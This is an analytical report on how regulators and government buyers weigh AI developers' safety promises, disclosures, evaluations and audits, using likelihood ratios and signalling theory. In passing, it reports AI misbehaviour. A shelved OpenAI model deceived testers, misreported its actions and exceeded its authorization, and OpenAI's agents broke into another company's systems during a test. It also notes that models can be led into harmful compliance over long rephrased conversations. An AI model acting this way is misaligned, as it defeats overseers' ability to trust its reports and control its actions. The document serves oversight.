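# How regulators and government buyers weigh safety assurances and audits from competing AI developers

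## The decisions officials make and the evidence developers give them

A safety assurance is anything an AI company offers to show that it or one of its systems is safe, such as a promise, a published report, a test result or an outside audit. Developers are the companies that train and supply advanced general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Governments are among the most important readers of their assurances. Regulators use them to judge whether a model may stay on the market or whether its developer has broken a rule, and purchasing offices use them to decide whose model to buy.

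Several developers describe their systems as safe, but the officials who must act on these claims can seldom check them. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out that most of the researchers able to evaluate the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. Competition makes the claims even harder to judge. A developer that is bidding against rivals or racing them to a release date gains from looking careful whether or not it is, and a careless company can publish much the same assurances as a careful one.

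Outside testing helps less than its name suggests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, examined OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days. SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit, but ended up with only four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A statement that outside biologists had tested the model before release would be true, but an official who learned they had only four days would give it much less weight.

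### Three decisions and what a mistake costs

Officials use this evidence for three purposes, and a report with enough evidence for one can have far too little for another.

An official deciding whether to clear or restrict a model must predict whether it will do serious harm in the hands of the people who will get it. European Union officials have real power to act on that prediction, because Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The US federal government has so far taken a softer line. An executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for vetting the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reported that participation is voluntary. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) were still urging the White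 House to publish the framework. Hatheway had objected in May, before the order, that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. That may be too harsh, since the government can at least learn from a review what is coming, but under a voluntary scheme a federal reviewer who finds a problem cannot block the release.

Clearing an unsound model can hurt people who never used it. Legislators have large harms in mind. California's statute on advanced AI, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Some of these mistakes are also permanent, because nobody can recall the copies once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Restricting a sound model, on the other hand, deprives hospitals, software defenders and everyone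 else of a useful tool, and teaches the developer that being careful brought it no benefit.

When officials enforce a duty, they look back at whether the developer published and reported what it had to and told the truth. This is a separate question from whether the model is dangerous, because a developer can comply with every rule and still release a dangerous model, or miss a reporting deadline for a harmless one. If officials penalise a developer for an honest statement that turned out to be wrong, its rivals will write vaguer reports, but letting false statements pass means developers can make them without penalty.

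A government buyer choosing a supplier needs to show only that one offer is better than another, not that the losing bidder is unsafe. It can often buy a little first and more later. Mistakes mainly harm the agency and the people it serves, through problems such as leaked records, wrong answers to benefit claimants, or a costly move to another system two years later. Excluding a sound supplier means paying more or settling for a weaker product. A buyer can also ask for evidence as a condition of the sale, which most regulators cannot do. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by some fifty researchers, recommends that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing, with the strongest ones for health and defence.

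### From promises to audits

Developers give officials five kinds of evidence, which can be ranked roughly by how much each requires the official to trust the developer.

A *commitment* is a promise about future conduct, such as not releasing a model that fails a stated test. Most large developers collect their commitments in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Officials can't verify a commitment when the developer makes it, because the promised conduct hasn't happened yet.

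*Disclosure* is information about what the developer has done or found. It usually comes in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes the model's tests and safeguards. Incident reports are also disclosures. Disclosures give officials something to check, but the developer chooses what to include, and NPR found that system cards can give little detail about how a result was obtained.

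The *developer's own evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be stopped from doing. Officials usually get the results in a system card, so this kind of evidence overlaps with the last one. A test result is still stronger than a general description, because the developer commits to a method and a number that somebody else might reproduce. Its weakness is that the company designs the test, runs it on its own model and scores the results.

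In an *outside evaluation*, another organisation runs the tests. It brings its own ideas about how a model might fail and has less to lose from bad results, but it depends on the developer for access and time, as SecureBio's four days show. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Even a test with enough time has limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to generalise results much beyond the settings of the test. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, still counts evaluations among the best evidence the industry has.

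An *audit* examines the company as well as the model. In Brundage and colleagues' definition, a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor looks at how the developer uses its models internally, protects them from theft and makes safety decisions, none of which a test of the released product would reveal. Audits vary greatly in depth, and Brundage and colleagues grade them on four AI Assurance Levels according to how much confidence an audit can support.

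The ranking is a rule of thumb, because an official can learn more from a developer's own test whose method and raw results are public than from a hurried audit with a confidential report. The word "audit" also covers narrower exercises than the one Brundage and colleagues mean. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a company followed its stated rules, so a company with weak rules can pass.

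### What the law makes developers supply

Jurisdictions differ in how much of this evidence officials get and how much a developer risks by presenting it misleadingly. The main instruments as of October 2026 were as follows.

| Instrument | What the developer must supply | To whom | Who checks it | What a false statement costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Technical documentation on request; for the models with the greatest risks, also evaluations, risk mitigation and reports of serious incidents. Signatories of the voluntary Code of Practice send in a safety framework and a report on each such model | The Commission's AI Office | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test a model itself or through experts it appoints | For incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request, up to 3% of worldwide turnover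 or €15m, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; a report with each new model; summaries of risk from internal use, by default every three months; incident reports within 15 days | The public; the Office of Emergency Services | No compulsory outside check; the Attorney General can sue | Up to $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours and a filed statement of ownership and contacts | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | No compulsory outside check; the Attorney General can sue | Up to $1m, then up to $3m; $1,000 a day for leaving a false ownership statement uncorrected |
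| Illinois SB 315, in stages from 1 January 2027 | Safety framework; summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports within 72 hours; from 2028, an annual audit | The public; the state emergency agency; for incidents, also the Attorney General | An independent third party that the developer retains | Violations of the act cost up to $1m, then up to $3m |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Nothing to the government; internal controls and an outside assessment, voluntarily | A committee of the company's own board | An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator | No penalty in the Accord |

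The European entries follow Articles 53, 55, 91, 92 and 101 of the Act. According to NPR, the Act recommends outside evaluation to large developers but does not require it. The AI Office's power to test a model therefore matters more in Europe than any duty to hire a tester. Developers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply.

California's and New York's laws use nearly the same wording. California's SB 53, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Statements that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also break the law if they fail to follow their own published framework. This makes the framework's commitments legally binding, though the developer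 writes them. The ban on false statements also covers smaller companies that train equally advanced models, but the clause on civil penalties names only large developers. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows the same gap in New York's law.

Neither state requires anyone outside the company to verify the contents. The report that accompanies a new model must state how far third-party evaluators took part, but a developer may lawfully report that none did. Developers may also redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, provided they describe the nature of the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk, the most useful documents, are exempt from both states' public-records laws, although each state may pass incident reports to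 other government bodies. A purchasing officer elsewhere could therefore ask officials in California or New York about a supplier's incidents, since they may well know more than the supplier has published on its website.

Illinois departs from this pattern. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework and audit duties both start on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the audit duty as an annual compliance audit, which is the narrower kind. NPR's report that no law yet mandates third-party evaluation is still correct, and even in 2028 an Illinois auditor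 will not necessarily have to test a model.

The American penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies that face them. For a developer just over the $500 million threshold, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. For one with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.005%, while the European maximum of 3% would come to $600 million. New York first set its maximum fines at $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to a tenth in a March 2026 amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Fines can add up over several violations, and a lawsuit also brings embarrassment and forces the developer to produce documents, which may hurt more than the fine. Even so, the risk of a $1 million fine for a false statement is not enough on its own to make a developer's statements credible.

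The Accord has the widest reach of the American instruments but the least force. The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. It commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside assessment and a board committee that receives the reports, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Officials who want to see an outside assessment will have to ask for it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method.

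### How far a piece of evidence should move an official

Officials can compare all this evidence using the *likelihood ratio*, a simple measure from probability theory. A developer is *sound* if its safeguards meet the standard the official applies, and *unsound* if they do not. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability that a sound developer would produce it divided by the probability that an unsound one would. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is worthless, however impressive it looks, because both kinds of developer are equally likely to produce it.

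Suppose an official knows nothing about a developer and starts from a 50% chance that it is sound. Among 200 such developers, 100 would be sound and 100 unsound. Suppose also that 95 of the sound developers and 90 of the unsound ones would state that their models are safe. Of the 185 making that statement, 95 are sound, so hearing it from a developer raises the probability that the developer is sound from 50% to about 51%. The likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06.

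Suppose instead that the developer has passed an audit that 90 of the sound developers would pass and 30 of the unsound ones. It is then one of 120 that pass, 90 of which are sound, so the probability that it is sound is 75%. The ratio of the two pass rates is 3. The probability depends mostly on how many unsound developers pass. Raising the number of sound developers that pass from 90 to 100 would increase it only to 77%, whereas reducing the number of unsound ones that pass from 30 to 10 would increase it to 90%.

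Failing the same audit is more informative than passing it. Ten sound developers and 70 unsound ones would fail, so the probability that a failing developer is sound drops to 10 in 80, or 12.5%. If developers disclose only their passes, officials miss the more informative results.

For other starting points there is a short rule, which works in odds (the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false):

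odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 1, or 75%. A more suspicious official who started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, would end at 3 to 4, or 43%. The two officials can agree about the audit and still disagree about the developer, so finding out which one they disagree about saves time in a meeting.

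The percentages here are invented. An official has to estimate how often sound and unsound developers pass an audit, because nobody has a list of each from which to count. The estimate is rough, but making it is useful because the official has to consider how easily an unsound developer could have produced the same document.

Officials can most easily mislead themselves when they combine separate pieces of evidence. They can multiply the ratios from two audits only if the second auditor could have caught what the first one missed. In that case, two audits with a ratio of 3 each give a combined ratio of 9, which raises the 50% chance to 90%. If both auditors worked from the same files, chosen by the developer, the second report adds almost nothing and the chance stays close to 75%.

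## What a safety commitment is worth

An official can't check a promise when the developer makes it, so its value as evidence depends on which developers would be willing to make it. If unsound developers would make it as readily as sound ones, even a solemnly worded promise has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is no evidence that the developer is sound.

### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if making it costs the same whether it is true or false. In the standard analysis, published by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in 1982, one party knows something and sends a free message about it to a second party, who acts on the message. The second party can learn more from the message when the two parties' interests are more closely aligned.

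Suppose an official decides how widely a developer may release a model, on a scale from 0 to 100, and wants the number to match the model's safety, which is equally likely to lie anywhere on that scale. The developer knows how safe the model is and wants a number 10 points higher than that. The official can't trust an exact figure, because the developer would inflate it. But the developer can credibly say whether the model is above or below 30. If it says "above", the official allows 65, the middle of that range, and if it says "below", the official allows 15. A developer whose model is at 20 wants 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it has no reason to lie. If the developer wanted 25 extra points instead of 10, no message would be credible.

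A developer seeking clearance or a contract usually wants approval whether or not its model is safe, so its statements against its own interest deserve more weight than its assurances. A developer that tells a regulator its model is more dangerous than expected risks being restricted, although a claim that a model is alarmingly good at hacking also advertises it to buyers of security software.

### When a signal separates sound from unsound

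Michael Spence's 1973 article on the job market showed how people can make themselves believed when words won't do it. Employers can't see how able an applicant is. A degree can tell them, even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that able people find it much easier to complete. A *costly signal* works the same way for developers: it informs because it costs an unsound developer more than a sound one. The gap has to straddle what the developer gains from being believed:

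cost to a sound developer < value of being believed < cost to an unsound developer

Suppose a developer would gain $100m if a government believed its safeguards met the standard. It offers to pay the government $200m if an outside test finds that they don't. Preparing for the test costs $30m. If the safeguards do meet the standard, the developer still has a 5% chance of failing through bad luck, which adds an average of $10m. The offer then costs it $40m and leaves it $60m ahead. If the safeguards fall short and the chance of failing is 65%, the developer expects to pay $130m on top of the $30m, and would lose $60m by making the offer. Only developers whose safeguards meet the standard would make it, so the government can learn from the offer, before the test begins, that the safeguards are adequate.

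Suppose the test is weaker, and an unsound developer fails it only 25% of the time. The offer then costs that developer $80m on average but still leaves it with a net gain of $20m, so both kinds of developer make the offer. The official's estimate therefore stays at 50%, even though the wording and the penalty haven't changed.

Raising the value of being believed has the same effect as weakening the test. If being believed were worth $200m, an unsound developer would pay the $160m. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major share sales, so a signal that costs enough to deter unsound developers when an ordinary contract is at stake may not cost enough in the months before a sale.

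In practice, developers' costs vary, so the offer rarely separates sound developers from unsound ones completely. If 80 of 100 sound developers and 20 of 100 unsound ones would make the offer, the likelihood ratio is 4, and seeing the offer raises the official's estimate that a developer is sound from 50% to 80%.

The same arithmetic applies to promises backed by law. If an unsound developer gains $100m from a false promise and has a 50% chance of being caught, being caught must cost it more than $200m to deter it. California's maximum fine of $1m is far below that.

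### Four ways of paying for a signal

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner sorted costly signals into four kinds in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), written for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The kinds differ in when the sender incurs the cost. The scheme comes from research on how states convince each other of their intentions. The last column below applies it to an unsound developer.

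| Kind | When the sender pays | AI example | How an unsound developer limits the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only on breaking its word | A public promise to test models | It words the promise vaguely, or rewrites it later |
| Sunk costs | At the start, with no way to recover the money | A large testing facility | It is rich enough not to mind |
| Instalment costs | Later, and repeatedly | Continuing verification of its systems by outsiders | It stops after the first payments |
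| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn the money back | Research into models whose reasoning people can interpret | It earns the money back from a better product, safe or not |

Most safety promises are a form of tying hands. As *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains, tying hands penalises the signaller only if it reneges, so the signal's value depends entirely on the consequences of reneging. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner gave a company example of instalment costs, in which Anthropic held back its Claude chatbot until a rival had released a comparable product. Anthropic lost more sales the longer it waited, but it could stop waiting whenever it chose.

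### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework first published in September 2023, contained the strictest well-known promise in the industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On paper this was a good signal, because keeping the promise would badly disrupt a developer that lacked safeguards but would seldom require a pause from one that had them ready.

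Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. In announcing it, Anthropic (2026) said it was reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent. It also told Business Insider, as Firstpost reported, that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that Anthropic could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". In terms of the separating condition, he was saying that even a sound developer would lose more from a pause than it would gain from being believed. If he is right, the pledge was always worth less than readers assumed, because Anthropic would have kept it only while it had little to lose by doing so.

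Nobody outside Anthropic could have verified the pledge. Anthropic itself judged whether a model had reached the next level, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Karnofsky believes Anthropic did not make unreasonable calls. Outsiders still could not tell whether a developer had never needed to pause or had tested leniently.

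Anthropic reversed the pledge simply by issuing a new version of a document, and it issued three more versions by 26 May. The damage to its reputation is harder to establish. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows the developers closely, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many informed outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered all such commitments worthless. Yet in July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies, still ranked Anthropic first, with a C+. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their promises to pause unilaterally, so an official has little reason to mark Anthropic down against those rivals on this point. It is better to give less weight to any pledge that a developer can withdraw alone. An official can infer little from a withdrawal about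 whether the safeguards themselves got worse, and an open withdrawal is more useful than a promise that would have failed without notice.

Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group The Midas Project, also notes that Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy California's law shortly before it took effect. The law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so Anthropic is legally bound to follow the thin document, while the detailed policy that most people have read remains voluntary.

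### A shelved model and interrupted training

OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what it was authorized to do.

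Holding back the new model cost OpenAI the extra sales it expected, at least for a while. Anyone can confirm that the model is not on sale, but outsiders can't check the test results from an announcement. OpenAI can also release the model later. It had commercial reasons to wait, too. Customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, and a release that went wrong could have brought lawsuits while the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the industry.

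Holding the model back is still better evidence than a promise, because OpenAI took the loss immediately and published bad news about its own product. To estimate how strong this evidence is, the official should compare developers that all received the same bad test results. If 60 of 100 sound developers would hold the model back, and 30 of 100 unsound ones would do so for commercial reasons, the likelihood ratio is 2, which raises a 50% estimate that OpenAI is sound to 67%. The decision is not evidence about the models OpenAI already sells.

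OpenAI's interruptions of training are weaker evidence. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test, OpenAI's own staff decided how quickly to resume training and evaluating the same models after only partial repairs, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). A week of idle training costs a sound and an unsound developer about the same. A pause distinguishes them only if someone outside the company decides when the repairs are good enough, because the unsound developer then has to wait longer. Attorneys general may have a say in OpenAI's case, because they secured commitments on this type of decision when the company restructured. Those commitments have an enforcer outside the company, which Anthropic's pledge never had.

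### Promises to let evaluators in

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic said its evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it.

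A company can easily promise access to outside evaluators, but keeping that promise means letting them see more and more over time of what it would rather keep private. This is harder for a company with unsound safety practices, because it has more to hide. The evaluators also know what access they received, so they can say whether the company kept its promise.

OpenAI's first agreements with outside assessors show that a contract can deliver much less than a pledge. On 16 November it signed with four assessors. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but found their access nothing like an employee's. Apollo Research, which will look for models that covertly work against their developers, has a team of six for four months, and Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks. The assessors can't read the company's internal chat and can talk only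 to some staff. None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed also called this a retreat, though they have their own dispute with the company. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase that meets its commitments under the White House Accord. An official can give OpenAI credit only for the access it has granted so far.

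Both companies had other reasons to make the pledge. A company planning a share sale wants to reassure investors, and accepting voluntary inspection may help it avoid compulsory inspection. The same caution applies to their support for slowing AI development. The Future of Life Institute noted that both companies had earlier endorsed a pause only on the condition that rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. A company may sincerely want such an agreement, but the agreement would also preserve its lead, and endorsing it commits the company to nothing unless the rivals agree.

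### How well developers have kept earlier promises

A developer's record is the best check on its next promise, and several researchers have tried to measure such records. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that signed eight commitments with the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

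All 16 companies in the study had signed safety commitments, and their average score was 53%. OpenAI got 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Apple 13%. On protecting model weights from theft, 11 of the 16 scored zero. An official who knew only that a company had signed could not have told whether its score was high or low.

A zero means that the researchers found no public proof, and for most of the commitments the companies had never agreed to publish any, so these figures do not show the share of promises kept. The scores can also overstate compliance. Companies that make no images or audio got full marks for labelling AI-generated ones, and Meta earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with charities, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

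At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks, a commitment that is relatively easy to check. The Midas Project (2025) reported the following February that most of the 16 companies it tracked had not met every part of their commitments. By late 2025, eight of the 20 companies that had signed by then had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

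Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found many commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted every good practice already in use in the industry would have scored 54%, three times the median score.

Even when a framework set a clear number, the developer could argue that it didn't apply. According to Gallagher, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit was not meant for coding models. OpenAI similarly called its framework ambiguous when critics said a coding model lacked safeguards the framework required. Gallagher's organisation campaigns on these issues and the companies dispute its readings, but no independent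 body existed to settle either dispute before release.

The most detailed later study, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. For 64% of material changes, including additions, the developer's own account of the revision did not tell readers what had changed and in which direction. Developers left 70% of weakenings unidentified by this test, compared with 52% of strengthenings. For 30% of material changes, the account did not mention even the general area of the change. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold partly by a doubling of research speed from 2020–2024 rates. It replaced that threshold with one that refers only to "historical rates", and announced that it had "sharpened"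 its capability levels.

Zhu measured whether developers revised their commitments, not whether they complied with them, so a developer could weaken its text and still behave well. Claude models, made by one of the companies in the study, did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently. The models agreed well on which changes were material, but less well on whether a developer had fully or only partly announced a change, so the looser figure is safer to quote. California requires developers to justify material changes, and the European Code of Practice requires a changelog of how and why a framework changed, but neither requires a list of every commitment affected. An official who wants that list has to ask for it or compare the two versions.

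### Wealth and expense

Costly signals give rich firms an advantage. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) recommends signalling as a tool for regulators, but acknowledges that even well-intentioned companies may be unable to afford better practices. The $40m signal in the worked example is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $20 billion and 8% for one with $500m. A small developer bidding for a $20m contract would never send that signal, whether or not its practices were sound, so the lack of one should not count against it.

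The official can often redesign the signal. If the agency paid for the test and set the forfeit at $40m, the offer would cost a sound developer $2m on average and an unsound one $26m. On a $20m contract, only the sound developer would gain from making the offer, whatever their size. The White House study also gives reason not to explain everything by money. The six large members of an industry safety body averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. That gap may partly reflect who can afford to write reports, but Apple, one of the richest companies, came last.

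Critics also object, rightly, that spending money doesn't make a model safe. The separating condition already allows for this, because a cost that falls equally on sound and unsound developers doesn't help anyone tell them apart. Anthropic and its partner Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide, but an unsound developer could spend as much if it helped to win customers. Even a genuine sacrifice, which can show that a company cares about safety, doesn't show that its safeguards work. That requires evidence about the safeguards themselves.

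### Questions to ask of any commitment

- What observable act would break it, and who decides whether that has happened?
- What would keeping it cost a developer whose safeguards work, and what would it cost one whose safeguards don't?
- Who outside the company could detect a breach, from which records, and how soon?
- Does the loss from being caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceed what the developer gains from being believed?
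- Can the developer change it alone? If so, keep a dated copy and ask for a marked-up comparison with each new version.
- Is it in the document that the law obliges the developer to follow, or in a more generous one beside it?
- Does it lapse if a rival refuses to do the same?
- Would the developer have done this anyway, because of a lawsuit, a share sale or a product that wasn't ready?

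## What disclosed evidence shows, and what silence shows

An official who reads a system card with good results on six dangers has to decide what to infer about a seventh that the card doesn't mention.

### Why silence can count as bad news

Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and wants the official to think it is high. It can publish the score or keep quiet, but it can't publish a false one.

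At first the official assumes that a silent developer is average and assigns it a score of 50. Developers scoring above 50 gain by publishing, so they publish. The remaining silent developers have scores from 0 to 50, which average 25. Once the official realises this and lowers the estimate to 25, developers scoring between 25 and 50 publish too, and the official lowers the estimate to 12.5, then 6.25. The estimate keeps falling because the best developer in any silent group scores above the group's average and gains by publishing. The process stops only when the one developer still silent has a score of 0 and gains nothing by publishing.

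Economists call this *unravelling*. Milgrom set out the argument in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), and Sanford Grossman made it the same year in an article on warranties. If unravelling worked perfectly, officials would not need to compel disclosure. But it rests on three assumptions that are doubtful for AI developers: that every developer has a score, that publishing it costs nothing, and that officials assume the worst about developers who don't publish.

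### How bad results stay hidden

A developer may be silent because it never ran the test. Ronald Dye in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon in 1988, worked out what happens when outsiders can't tell whether a firm is hiding evidence or has none. Suppose 100 developers have scores, spread evenly as before, and another 100 have none. Those without a score would average 50 if somebody tested them. If the developers scoring below some level *t* stay silent, there are *t* of them, with an average score of *t*/2. The official sees one silent group, and the average of that group is:

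(100 × 50 + *t* × *t*/2) ÷ (100 + *t*)

A developer scoring exactly *t* must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this average has to equal *t*. Multiplying out gives *t*² + 200*t* = 10,000, so *t* is about 41. Developers that score below 41 can stay silent and be treated as if they scored 41, because the official can't distinguish them from the 100 that have no evidence.

The cut-off would drop to 24 if only one developer in ten had no evidence, and to 9 if it were one in a hundred. Officials can thus learn more from a developer's silence by getting every developer to run the test, even if they can't make anyone publish the result. The model's assumption that having no evidence is a matter of luck favors developers, because one that expects to fail can choose not to run the test.

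Publishing may also harm a developer by revealing a trade secret, helping an attacker, or giving a rival's sales team a quotation. If the harm is equivalent to losing *c* points, a developer scoring *t* compares *t* − *c* with the *t*/2 it gets by staying silent, so developers scoring below 2*c* stay silent. If the harm is equivalent to 15 points, developers scoring below 30 withhold their scores. If a confidential channel to the official reduces the harm to 5 points, only those scoring below 10 do. Developers have real secrets, but an official can't accept every claim of secrecy without question. In a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*, a person who knew of past dealings with the companies said that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk.

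The last weakness is that officials may not read silence as sceptically as the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do so in a laboratory game. A sender learned a secret number from one to five and could either show it to a receiver or show nothing. Receivers earned more the closer they guessed to the number, while senders earned more the higher the guess. Under complete unravelling, only a sender with a one would have any reason to show nothing, and receivers would guess one whenever they saw nothing.

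Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. The researchers also asked the players what they expected of each other. Senders' expectations of how receivers would act strongly affected how much they withheld, and these expectations were right on average. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.

Most officials are like the receivers without feedback. They see few cases, and a developer may replace a model before anyone learns whether the missing result was bad. Misreading silence can greatly reduce disclosure. If half of a developer's readers treat silence as average and the other half reason correctly, silence is worth 25 + *t*/4 to the developer, and any developer scoring below 33 can stay silent.

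### A common list of questions

Policymakers should help customers understand what silence means, according to a VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure. An official can do this by deciding, before seeing any results, what every developer must report. A missing item then stands out, even in a well-written system card.

Silence about a test is stronger evidence that a developer is unsound when every developer has to run the test. Suppose there are 100 sound and 100 unsound developers, and 90 of the sound ones and 30 of the unsound ones would pass. If half of each group has run the test and developers publish only passes, the silent group contains 55 sound developers (50 that never ran the test and five that failed) and 85 unsound ones (50 that never ran it and 35 that failed). Silence then lowers the official's estimate that a developer is sound from 50% to 39%. If every developer has to run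 the test, the silent group contains only the ten sound and 70 unsound developers that failed, and silence lowers the estimate to 12.5%, the same as a published failure would.

Failed tests belong on the list because a developer can keep trying until it passes, then truthfully publish only the pass. Suppose an unsound developer tries five separate versions of the test, with a 30% chance of passing each. It has an 83% chance of getting at least one pass to publish, and a sound developer is almost certain to get one. The likelihood ratio of a published pass therefore drops from 3 to 1.2, which raises a 50% estimate that the developer is sound to only 55%.

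For each danger, the list should ask for:

- every test the developer ran, with its date and method, including those the model failed and those the developer abandoned
- the version of the model it tested, and whether customers get the same one
- results with and without the safeguards that customers' requests pass through
- any test it planned but did not run, and the reason
- what it changed after a failure, and the result when it tested again.

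When an item is missing, the official should ask why before drawing a conclusion. The answer usually matters more than the gap.

| Developer's answer | What to ask next | How to read the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| It never ran the test | Will it run the test now, or let somebody else do so? | Close to neutral if it agrees; close to a failure if the test is routine and it refuses |
| The test does not apply to this model | Who decided that, and had they seen a result? | Neutral if the decision came first and the reason holds for rivals' models too |
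| The result is secret | Will it show the result in confidence? | Judge the result itself if it agrees; otherwise treat the item as withheld |
| It gives no answer | Can it answer by a fixed date? | Treat the item as a failure after that date, and tell the developer so in advance |

A list can also discourage testing if officials punish a reported failure more than a missing test. A developer that found a fault, fixed it and reported both should be rated higher than one that never looked for faults.

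Lists also go out of date. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real use. A model can refuse a harmful request at first but comply as the user rephrases it over a long conversation. A developer could therefore complete a list of single-prompt tests and still tell the official very little. A list is more useful if it names the danger and the conditions of use, such as long conversations or access to software tools, and lets the developer add a better test than the one the official had in mind.

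### What transparency scorecards measure

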